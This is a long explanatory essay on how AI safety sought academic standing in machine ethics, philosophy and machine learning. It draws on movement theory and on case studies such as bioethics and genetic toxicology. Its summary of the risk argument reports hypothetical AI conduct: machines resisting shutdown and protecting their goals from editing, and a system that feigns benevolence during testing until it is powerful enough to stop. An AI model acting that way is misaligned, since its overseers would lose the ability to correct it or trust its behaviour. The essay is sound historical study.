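# How AI safety sought academic legitimacy through machine ethics, philosophy and machine learning

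## Who wanted AI safety to become an academic subject, and where could it go?

AI safety is a research field that grew out of the worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People in the field call this danger existential risk. (Engineers and governments often use "AI safety" more broadly, for anything that keeps an AI system from doing harm.) Around 2000, only a handful of people worked on the subject, and most had no university post. They wanted established researchers to publish on it, teach it, fund it and hire for it. Over the next two decades they sought this acceptance in machine ethics, philosophy and machine learning, sometimes one after another and sometimes at the same time. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross call this kind of organised attempt a scientific/intellectual movement.

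Researchers in a field can take up the research problem without believing the argument behind it. A computer scientist may spend years trying to stop robots from exploiting loopholes in their instructions and still think it absurd that a robot could cause human extinction.

### The argument

Its makers published the original argument piecemeal, over nearly half a century. In short form it runs:

1. Machines may come to surpass people at almost every kind of thinking.
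2. A very capable machine need not have good goals.
3. Most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. A mistake in the goals of the first such machine could therefore be irreversible.

The first step goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper begins the story of the "intelligence explosion" in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design a still better one, and so on. Whether the process takes off depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky, the most prolific early author on the subject, explained this to Horgan with some arithmetic in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose that an improvement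 of size δ lets the system find a further one of size kδ. If k stays above 1, each gain is bigger than the last. If k is constant and below 1, the gains add up to δ/(1 − k) and the explosion fizzles. Yudkowsky bets on the explosion, partly because computer chess did not run into diminishing returns when it passed the human level. But nobody had measured k, and Yudkowsky told Horgan that no graph of progress could show when AI would become capable of strong self-improvement.

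The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second step the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could plan superbly with the sole final goal of counting grains of sand. Bostrom argues that such a machine would not necessarily see what is morally right and act on it. Even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be a brilliant planner and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible. The argument about how likely engineers are to build one depends on Bostrom's further claim that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values.

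For the third step, Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, listed tendencies that should appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. A machine that is switched off makes no progress towards its goal, so survival is useful whatever the goal is. Energy and computing power are useful in the same way. Protecting the goal from editing is useful too, because a machine with a new goal would stop pursuing the present one. Omohundro expected these tendencies unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom, who calls the idea instrumental convergence, says more cautiously that many intelligent agents are likely to show them. Both picture a machine that pursues its goals very consistently. Burden questions that picture because people are the most generally intelligent beings we know of, and they do not obviously maximise anything. Burden leaves open whether a superintelligence,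 a system far beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would be different.

The best-known example in the literature illustrates the fourth step. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team that mistakenly builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and it can defeat every attempt to correct it because it plans better than anyone who might object. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues added in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that such a system might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. If so, good behaviour during testing would prove little, and engineers would lose their usual method of building something, watching it fail and repairing it.

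### The people and their standing

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI, as the institute has called itself since 2013, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which is nearly the opposite of its later purpose. It says Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that giving such an AI human values would be a problem in itself. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official mission until 2006 was still to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI.

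The institute had almost no academic standing. Yudkowsky never attended college, as Horgan notes, and published much of his early work directly on the web. Private donors funded the institute, including the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, according to the timeline. The institute mainly wanted labour from universities. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they were too small to do the needed research themselves and aimed to "seed" it elsewhere. They wanted theoretical computer scientists to study programs that rewrite themselves and keep their goals, and other researchers to use tools from game theory and economics to model how fast AI might grow. They hoped such rigorous work would attract scientists, graduate students and funding agencies.

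Bostrom had the academic standing that Yudkowsky lacked. By 2003 Bostrom was writing from Oxford's philosophy faculty, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute there, a research centre on humanity's long-term prospects that lasted until 2024. Yudkowsky gained some standing from his association with Bostrom. The short reference list of Bostrom's 2003 paper includes two of Yudkowsky's web pages, and in 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, contributed the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

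The third home of the idea was online. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky's long series of posts there on reasoning, morality and AI led to LessWrong, a community blog. Readers argued with a post in the comments within hours, but no academic hiring committee would give credit for it. The community supplied recruits and later overlapped heavily with effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good per unit of effort.

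AI safety's early associations also hurt its standing with scientists. Many of its early supporters were transhumanists, who hope to enhance human beings through technology, and outsiders encountered the topic through the "singularity", the moment when machine progress outruns human understanding. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two of that idea's main popularisers, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden, who recounts this, finds the scepticism reasonable because the ideas were so speculative at the time.

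### Three fields around 2005

Machine ethics was the newest of the three and seemed the most welcoming. It asks how to build machines that make moral decisions, and it formed as a field at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in the autumn of 2005. *Robot Be Good* counts this as the first international symposium on the subject. Its authors, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, helped to organise the symposium and were an example of the collaboration it called for. *The status of machine ethics* (2007), a report on the meeting, appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal that philosophers and AI researchers share. AAAI's list of papers includes one on Asimov's laws of robotics and another on a mobile robot guided by utilitarian principles.

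Good work in this field meant making a computer follow a moral theory, at least in some small domain. The Andersons did this for the version of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and displeasure. For each possible action, their procedure multiplies three numbers for each person affected: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 down to −2), its duration, and its probability. It adds up the products and picks the action with the highest total. The Andersons thought this too crude as ethics and preferred a theory with several duties that can outweigh one another, which requires a rule for settling conflicts between them.

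Most of their colleagues worked with explicit rules too. Bill Hibbard, in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, complained that every paper on implementation used logic except one, which trained a neural network. Hibbard had a grievance, since the symposium had rejected his paper on superintelligent machines, but anyone can check this complaint against the published papers. Machine ethics is easy to confuse with AI ethics, the study of the moral and social effects of AI in use. Peter Asaro, in Public Seminar, traces AI ethics partly to machine ethics and places its concern with biased and discriminatory algorithms in the 2010s.

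Philosophy was far older and larger, and philosophers already discussed thinking machines. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think appeared in *Mind*, one of the discipline's leading journals. Philosophers build their reputations on journal articles and books from university presses. The best journals reject the great majority of submissions, often after many months. A good paper states a thesis exactly, draws the needed distinctions and answers the objections an informed opponent would raise. It does not need an experiment, so an argument about machines that did not yet exist was acceptable in principle. Bostrom's 2012 paper, also in *Minds and Machines*, follows this pattern and answers objections that readers of David Hume and Derek Parfit might raise.

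Machine learning was the hardest field to enter. Its researchers build programs that improve at a task by learning from data, and in 2005 much of the work was statistical, such as sorting images or documents or predicting one quantity from others. A good paper presented a new method with either a theorem about it or better results than earlier methods on a shared dataset. The four-step argument was about systems that nobody could run, and it had no dataset and, for a long time, no theorem.

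Machine-learning researchers usually publish their finished work at conferences, whereas most disciplines use conferences to discuss unfinished work and treat the later journal article as the one that counts. Researchers submit complete papers to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (now NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning, where other researchers review them. The organisers reject most of the papers and publish the rest in permanent proceedings. The process takes a few months and has a yearly deadline. A journal could easily take more than a year, by which time a newer method might have beaten the one in the article. Because conferences were faster, everyone read the latest results there, and hiring committees and employers came to judge candidates by their conference papers. Good journals existed, and researchers used them for longer treatments.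 But few machine-learning researchers would see an article on AI risk that an outsider had published in a respectable journal of philosophy or futures studies.

### What to call it

From 2001, Yudkowsky called the subject "Friendly AI". By 2010 he and his colleagues defined this as AI whose benevolent motivations stay reliably stable as it improves itself. The name doesn't convey that fairly technical idea, and someone new to it would think of a polite robot. It was also one organisation's own term, and that organisation had "Singularity" in its name.

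The institute started by changing its name. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to a separate body called Singularity University, and agreed to the change to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) explained that it chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". It cited bodies such as the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as models. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the new name among other improvements under Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director from 2011 to 2015, including better relations with AI researchers.

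Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the second name is a joke) that he coined "AI safety" in 2010. It was short for "AI safety engineering", a programme he set against machine ethics. He acknowledges in a footnote that an engineering journal had printed "safe AI" in 1995. The phrase associated the subject with work that engineers already respected, and it was broad enough to cover self-driving car crashes. The paper reported that most top researchers now accepted the name, and that a field once dismissed as science fiction or pseudoscience was becoming mainstream. Its evidence for the name includes web links, several of them to the movement's own sites, so it is better evidence of what insiders had settled on than of what other computer scientists thought.

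The origin of "alignment" is less clear. Rob Bensinger, in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, recalls that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, suggested the term to MIRI in 2014. Another contributor to the same discussion asked Russell at an event and reports that he denied coining it. MIRI used the word in the title of a technical research agenda that year. The word sounds like a property one might test a system for. A comment in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces nearly every current use at least partly to MIRI, including use by OpenAI and DeepMind.

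The term "alignment" spread to researchers who did not share the concern about existential risk behind it. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by a researcher who had worked on existential risk for years, recalls that most AI researchers were not thinking about the problem at first, and that many doubted it was real or found it silly to talk about a program's intentions. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, changed their minds. It could translate or answer questions if a user primed it cleverly, but it did not follow instructions, because OpenAI had trained it only to continue text. Getting it to follow instructions became a practical problem that had to be solved to make a useful product. Researchers took over "alignment" as the name for this work, so someone can now work on alignment full time without having an opinion about extinction.

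### Main dates

- **1965:** I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion.
- **2000:** Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- **2003:** Bostrom publishes the paperclip example.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute; machine ethics holds its first symposium.
- **2008:** Oxford University Press publishes *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with Yudkowsky's chapter on AI.
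- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- **2014:** Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings the argument to a wide public.
- **2015:** AI researchers and people worried about existential risk meet at a conference in Puerto Rico.
- **2016:** Machine-learning researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- **2023:** Twenty-eight countries sign a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

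## How does a contested idea win a place in academia?

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) ask which social conditions help a group change what a discipline works on. They draw on sociologists' studies of a range of such groups, including some that failed. They start from research on protest, which suggests that people with a shared complaint take to the streets only if somebody organises them, raises money and describes the complaint in words that move others. Frickel and Gross think new ideas in science spread in much the same way, although academics use different tactics. They found a journal, run a conference or hire a like-minded colleague, and they risk their reputations by doing so.

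Frickel and Gross explain an idea's acceptance by its social causes rather than its truth. AI safety's success or failure as a movement would therefore not show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Was AI safety a movement in this sense?

Frickel and Gross define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". They give it six features:

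- Its core members share a fairly coherent programme and know that they share it.
- The programme breaks with what the field expects of good work. Research that nobody minds is ordinary science and needs no movement.
- It is political, because attention, posts and money are scarce and the movement wants some of them to go to different people.
- Its members organise.
- It lasts for a limited time.
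- It may aim at a new topic, a new theory, a new method or a new boundary between fields.

By 2010 AI safety had a written research programme, an institute and an online community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a later, much larger version of this community, which web forums, career advising and forecasting help hold together.

Resistance is harder to establish, because one would have to show that people knew the argument and used their position to keep it out. Most AI researchers in 2005 were not thinking about it. The machine ethics symposium's rejection of Hibbard's paper on superintelligent machines may be an early example, but reviewers also reject papers for being weak. Rees's comparison of the singularity with the Rapture was hostile, but he is an astronomer and had no say over what computer scientists published.

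The founders' academic standing is a bigger problem for the definition. "Others in the community" suggests that a movement's members belong to the community too, and Frickel and Gross expect its leaders to have high standing there. They count this as a difference from ordinary social movements, whose leaders rarely come from the elite. Yudkowsky had no degree and belonged to no academic department. Frickel and Gross do allow for newcomers. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post about the theory, cites their example of women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that its accepted wisdom did not fit their experience. But those scholars had joined the field, while researchers worried about existential risk from AI built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's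 insularity* describes.

The Singularity Institute of 2000 therefore fits the definition badly. It was closer to a very small social movement that wanted something from scientists. The definition fits better from about 2005, when Bostrom had a research centre at Oxford and could pursue the programme from inside philosophy. In machine learning, it applies only after people with standing in the field took part. This also affects how much to expect from the theory, because its propositions come largely from movements that insiders led.

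### Four conditions for success

Frickel and Gross propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with the mainstream is risky, and they doubt that anyone does it purely to get ahead, so the dissenters must have a real grievance. Senior academics are in the best position to take the risk. One of their examples is Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to Talcott Parsons's then-dominant sociology led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations.

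Frickel and Gross propose that a movement is more likely when eminent researchers have complaints about their field's aims. The history of AI safety would support this if eminent AI researchers had complained before safety work spread in their field, and would count against it if they joined only afterwards. The founding of the Singularity Institute is already a counterexample, but a mild one because the proposition is only about likelihood.

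They also think movements do better with access to resources, above all money and opportunities to publish. Jobs and prestige matter too, and members eventually need secure academic posts. Less prominent members help by doing the routine research that makes a movement respectable and by taking on chores such as editing and organising conferences.

AI safety had donors' money early on but few posts or publications. If money matters most, more researchers should take up its ideas after large donations, even where conferences and departments still reject them. If posts matter more, donations should achieve little until they pay for fellowships or professorships. Growth after a donation may have other causes, though, since donors may prefer a field that is already growing. Industry jobs also complicate the test, because a movement whose members work in companies could grow large without winning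 over any department, and Frickel and Gross were thinking mostly of university jobs.

A third proposition, from Frickel and Gross, is that a movement will tend to grow faster if its members can meet potential recruits repeatedly, in places such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and especially departments with graduate programmes. LessWrong gave AI safety sustained contact with readers, but it could not offer them a supervisor or a thesis topic. Career histories would support the proposition if they showed that most researchers came to the subject through a supervisor, a laboratory or a workshop. Recruitment through a blog would support the general point about contact but cast doubt on the importance of academic places. If many researchers had changed course after only reading a book, that would count against the proposition.

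Finally, a movement has to frame its ideas to connect with what people in the field already care about, including their self-image. Researchers think of themselves as a certain kind of thinker, perhaps a rigorous theorist or a careful experimenter, and they want their work to fit that image. The Singularity Institute changed its name partly for this reason. According to Frickel and Gross, movements also need an account of what they stand for, a story about their origins and a way to distinguish themselves from competitors.

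The best evidence that framing matters would be a case where only the wording changed and researchers then took up a problem they had ignored. The spread of the word "alignment" doesn't qualify, because GPT-3 had meanwhile given companies a practical reason to care. It would also be circular to infer from an idea's spread that its framing resonated. Evidence from before the idea spread is better, such as referees' reports or an audience's reactions to two versions of the same proposal.

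Understanding Society doubts that Frickel and Gross offer a general theory, because they list favourable conditions but say little about how a particular institution, network or source of money changes what researchers think and do. Two older studies supply some of that detail, one about how scientists keep people out and the other about why they change topics.

### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) noted that philosophers had never agreed on what separates science from other activities, yet scientists, editors and funders drew the line every day. He called this "boundary-work". Scientists describe science to the public in ways that exclude rivals, which protects their own authority, jobs and money.

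One of his examples is the quarrel over phrenology in Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that a bigger organ means a stronger faculty, so a person's character can be read from the bumps on the skull. Their critics objected that the theory was too vague to refute. The philosopher William Hamilton tested one claim, that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. George Combe, Edinburgh's leading phrenologist, answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He also told audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves, which challenged the experts' right to decide.

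The anatomists won. The university refused Combe its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not give them a section. But a field can shut out a group and still use some of its ideas, as scientists did with ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, who had started phrenology.

Boundary work against an idea does not show that the idea is good. Combe compared his position with Galileo's, but the shape of a skull does not reveal a person's character. Evidence of boundary work against AI safety would be a senior researcher describing the subject as science fiction or religion and then denying it a conference session, a grant or a post. A rude remark with no such consequence is much weaker evidence. People in AI safety also drew boundaries, as when Yampolskiy set "AI safety engineering" against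 machine ethics.

### Doable problems

Most scientists already have a research topic, and to change it they may have to learn new techniques, buy equipment and hire different staff. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura asked why so many of them did so anyway when a new approach to cancer appeared.

Fujimura's answer was that the approach gave scientists "doable" problems. A problem is doable if a scientist can gather the money, space, staff, skills and materials it needs, find an audience for the results, and finish soon enough to publish and win the next grant. A virologist told her that funders would not support anyone who warned them to expect no progress for five years. The new approach combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or "oncogenes", with standard techniques for copying, reading and moving pieces of DNA. By the early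 1980s, a laboratory with a different specialty could adopt both and reasonably hope for results.

The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects in 1983, worth $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, worth $103.2 million. It created the category in 1983, so better labelling may explain some of the increase. Fujimura found that by 1984 researchers were joining oncogene research mainly because so many others had.

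In 2005, even a machine learning graduate student who accepted the argument about superintelligence had no comparable tools to work with. If Fujimura's explanation applies to machine learning, uptake there should have depended on someone supplying experiments and measures of progress, and researchers who rejected the argument should have been willing to use them. If framing explains uptake instead, better wording should have made a large difference even before any tools existed.

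### A scale for uptake

Frickel and Gross call a movement successful if it gains adherents and prestige and becomes reasonably stable as an institution. There is a lot of room between that and complete failure. For comparing machine ethics, philosophy and machine learning, a scale with four steps is handy. It is not part of their theory:

1. The field publishes work by outsiders.
2. Members of the field reply to it.
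3. Members work on the idea themselves.
4. The field creates posts and courses for it.

Reaching the second step means that somebody thought the idea worth their time, but not necessarily that they agreed with it, since a reply can be hostile. The third step is a bigger change because researchers then spend their own careers on the subject. A field can also skip steps. A donor may pay for a professorship before many of the field's members care about the idea, and researchers may take up a problem without having read the outsiders who first raised it.

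The research problem and the argument for existential risk need separate scores. If a hundred computer scientists work on a safety problem and two of them worry about human extinction, the problem has reached the third step in their field, but the argument has barely reached it. The amount of work at each step also matters, because one chapter accepted by a sympathetic editor is weak evidence about a whole discipline.

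### Frickel's advice to MIRI

MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor, knew about this research. In July 2014 it published *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview by its director, Luke Muehlhauser, who had already given advice on academic publishing in 2011. Muehlhauser summarised the six features and four propositions, which he called promising but only a starting point, and asked who could use such a theory outside sociology. Neither of them mentions AI.

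Frickel thought the most likely users were academics who want to change the direction of their own field. In his view, ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances, so new ideas are "necessary but insufficient". He said many scientists are comforted by the largely mistaken belief that the best new ideas win. His example was climate change. Climate scientists had good data and a theory that explained them, but the people who denied the problem organised first and blocked policies to cut emissions. The scientists later produced more data and became better organised.

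In this example, organisation helped the side that was wrong, so good organisation is no reason to believe a movement's claims. Testing the theory on AI safety is also difficult because MIRI's director knew by 2014 at the latest what successful movements were supposed to do. If people in AI safety afterwards looked for prestigious allies and friendlier wording, they may have been following the theory, and their behaviour would then be poor independent evidence for it. The interview does not show that MIRI changed any plan because of the theory.

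### Bioethics and the gap that doctors left

Muehlhauser moved on to the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he studied how earlier fields had grown. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) covers bioethics most thoroughly, and bioethics is also the most encouraging case for outsiders.

American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Robert Baker, whose history Muehlhauser relies on here, points out that from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. Heart transplants, a shortage of dialysis machines, and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated, then raised pressing questions about what was permissible. Doctors mostly did not want to spend their time on these questions, but theologians,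 philosophers and lawyers did. They had already studied them by the time government commissions and courts began to ask for expert advice in the 1970s.

In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent did. There had been no demand for textbooks, so teachers used one by two bioethicists, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and new doctors learned to discuss ethics in its terms. Medicine reached the top of the scale of uptake, where a subject is taught in courses, while many doctors still resented bioethicists.

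Baker's comparison with Europe makes the explanation more convincing. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but in Britain and the Netherlands their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists remained minor figures. So new technology alone did not create the field. Money probably helped too, and Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders, including the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, had spent $10–20 million by the end of the 1970s on things such as research centres, fellowships and courses. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but admits that this is hard to know and that the funders were lucky.

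AI safety's founders had also found a gap, but there was no demand for their advice, because nobody in 2005 had to make a decision about superintelligence. By contrast, a judge deciding whether doctors could switch off a patient's ventilator needed advice at once.

### Cryonics and nanotechnology

Two other subjects in Muehlhauser's study, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew very slowly. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people whom medicine can no longer keep alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Companies have preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom.

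Supporters of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they got a good deal of press. They were also dismissive of cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, and of chemists. These were the scientists closest to the new fields and the ones they could most naturally have recruited. Those scientists resented the attention given to claims with so little work behind them, and some wrongly suspected that large grants had followed.

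Cryobiologists responded to cryonics with boundary work. By one account, they publicly called its supporters frauds, changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that this account is by a cryonicist and may be biased. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative mostly excluded Drexler from what had been his own subject and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is what most people now mean by "nanotechnology". The word "alignment" later changed meaning in a similar way, though the original group kept using it for their work.

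Nobody has revived a frozen person or built Drexler's assemblers, and Muehlhauser concedes that doubts about feasibility could entirely explain the slow growth. He is very uncertain whether the publicity and the insults made any difference. It is safer to conclude only that these gave established scientists another reason to organise against people whose claims they already doubted.

### Law and economics

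Muehlhauser also describes law and economics, a movement that courted academics directly. It applies economic reasoning to legal rules and began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Its main organiser, Henry Manne, taught economics to law professors and judges in seminars that could last several weeks, and set up fellowships that paid for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts, mostly in law schools. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended a seminar.

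The research was also easy to start. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered, joking a little, that he got tenure for pointing out, in effect, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Bankruptcy lawyers had neglected the point, and a young scholar could turn it into articles. The meeting places and doable problems came at the same time as money from conservative foundations, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

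### Genetic toxicology

Insiders led the movement that Frickel himself studied. Geneticists had known since the 1940s that some chemicals cause mutations, and they used these chemicals as laboratory tools. In the late 1960s a small group of them began to warn that pesticides, drugs and food additives might be damaging human genes. Parents could pass this damage on, and it could build up in the population over generations. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel 2004) describes how these scientists turned their warning into a research field, genetic toxicology.

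Scientists founded the Environmental Mutagen Society early in 1969. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. By 1976 researchers in North America, Europe and Asia had set up eight more societies and four journals, along with regular conferences and training workshops. That year Congress passed a law on toxic substances that made mutations part of the safety testing of new chemicals, which created a market for the field's knowledge.

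All four conditions in the 2005 theory were present. The movement had a well-connected leader in Alexander Hollaender, who directed the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and the laboratory gave it staff and a base. Conferences and workshops brought in recruits. The founders also adapted their message. At first they stressed the need to protect the genes of future generations, but Allen (2005) recounts in a review of the book that they came to talk less about the gene pool, and cancer became the more common concern. Cancer threatens living people, and cancer researchers already had money and laboratories.

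That change is probably the closest parallel to AI safety among these cases. The work began with a concern about the distant future, but the field grew around a more immediate problem that could justify many of the same experiments. The field kept its first society's name and many of its methods, but the worry that inspired its founders became less prominent.

Frickel argues that it took a deliberate campaign to create the field, whereas older accounts by its own scientists make its rise look almost inevitable, as data piled up, somebody invented better tests and the public began to worry about pollution. He points out that research on chemical mutagens had accumulated for thirty years without producing a field, and that laboratories were organised around the organisms they studied, such as fruit flies or bacteria, with little comparison between them. His argument shows that data were not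 enough, but it is harder to separate the effect of the campaign from that of the demand for its results. *Genes and Environment*, a later account from Japan, mentions proposals in the United States to test pesticides and drugs for mutations in 1969 and 1970, just as the first society was starting. Federal support for basic research also fell by 10 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1971, which gave biologists at Oak Ridge good reason to look for a more practical subject.

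Genetic toxicology never became a discipline with its own departments everywhere, and Frickel calls its successes modest. He describes it as an interdiscipline, a field that lies between other fields and depends on them. Such fields are usually based in institutes, centres or programmes, which are easier to close than departments and do not control the hiring of new PhDs. The Future of Humanity Institute was such a base for AI safety.

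### How far to trust the comparisons

Genetic toxicology fits the theory well, but Frickel finished his book on the field only a year before he and Gross published the theory. The case therefore illustrates the theory but is not an independent test of it.

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as he saw it in 2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. Historians seldom write about fields that failed early, so his finding that the obvious methods (conferences, fellowships, professorships and so on) "often work" may come partly from studying fields that grew. He studied only bioethics in any depth and says his impressions of the other fields are even more likely to be wrong. He also had a stake in the subject, since he had led MIRI, and his new employer funded work on AI risk and expected to use the lessons there. He is open about his doubts,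 but a historian with no stake in AI might have picked different cases and noticed different things in them. The same caution applies to later histories by people who want to build a field, including a history of research on AI rights.

Hindsight is a problem for anyone explaining how a field gained acceptance. The doctors' silence looked like an obvious opening once bioethics had succeeded, but if bioethics had failed, the same silence might have looked like proof that medicine had no use for ethicists.

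Frickel told Muehlhauser that single case studies show little about the wider conditions in which movements succeed, and that he would like to see more comparisons, for instance of how movements arise in different disciplines. AI safety allows a small comparison of this kind, because an overlapping group of people took much the same argument to machine ethics, philosophy and machine learning. It is far from a controlled experiment, since the attempts did not all happen at the same time, the people learned from their earlier failures, and AI was changing quickly.

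## Should the first AI safety researchers have published in journals at all?

Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford wrote for journals as part of their jobs. The Singularity Institute had no university expecting it to publish, and from about 2009 to 2013 its staff and supporters argued, mostly on LessWrong, over whether journal articles were worth the effort. Both sides made predictions, and by early 2014 there was enough evidence to check some of them.

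In *A Less Wrong singularity article* (2009), Kaj Sotala, who later joined the institute's staff, passed on Robin Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky had never written up his arguments about the singularity in a standard academic style and submitted them, so outsiders had to read many blog posts before they could criticise them. Yudkowsky seemed to think writing such an article was a poor use of his time, so Sotala proposed that LessWrong's readers write it for him, on a wiki page, for a special issue of *Minds and Machines*.

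One commenter, who had reviewed models of the singularity for a paper, said that the lack of articles left nothing to cite for ideas that everyone in the community knew but nobody had published. Outsiders would think that an author who mentioned these ideas had invented them, while insiders would think the author had stolen them. Another commenter thought that the project would fail if it were a wiki page open to everyone, because each reader would wait for somebody else to start. *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012) lists the institute's peer-reviewed publications up to 2011, and the list includes no such article.

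### Muehlhauser's case for journals

In March 2011 Muehlhauser, who was not yet an intern at the institute, posted a much longer case. By his own estimate, he had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, and he thought the field had still not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001 on the most important issues. He partly blamed the institute, which had published nothing in an established journal.

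He thought that donors who knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article would trust the institute more, and that its views would look less "cult-like". Short articles with good references could also answer questions that newcomers kept asking, such as why one should not simply program an AI to maximise human happiness. The existing answers were scattered across dozens of posts that depended on one another. Able researchers who ignored anything without peer review might begin to help. Published arguments would also attract criticism, some of it correct.

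Muehlhauser admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal. He advised finding a co-author with a publication record, reading hundreds of articles to pick up the style, sending a good draft to the philosophers it discussed, and starting with the less prestigious journals. A doctoral student would learn most of this from a supervisor, but hardly anyone at the institute had one.

### Rewriting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

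His main example was "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 without a journal in mind. In the paper, Yudkowsky considered what goal to give a superintelligence. He proposed that the machine should work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed.

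Yudkowsky explained "volition" with a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You decide to take box A because you guess that the diamond is there, but it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, your decision is to take box A, but your volition is to take box B.

Muehlhauser objected that philosophers already had words for this. They would say that you want the diamond as an end and box A only as a means to it. Your preference for box B is an "informed desire", which you would have if you knew the facts. The literature on such desires was large and precise, and a journal would expect the author to choose one of its terms and cite the people who used it. MIRI's *2013 in Review* later listed John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among those who had worked on the idea before Yudkowsky. Some of the other changes were simple substitutions: a philosopher would write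 of uncertainty where Yudkowsky wrote of the "spread" of a person's extrapolated volition, and of inconsistency where he wrote of "muddle".

"Extrapolation" was harder to translate because Yudkowsky used it for two different things. In the box case, new information changes which box you choose, but you want the diamond all along. Growing up among other people could change what you want for its own sake, so you might no longer care about diamonds. Philosophers distinguish between these, and the difference would matter to anyone building the machine. The machine needs only the facts to correct a mistaken belief, but to work out how your basic desires would have changed, it must also choose one of many possible histories for you, and different histories could produce different desires.

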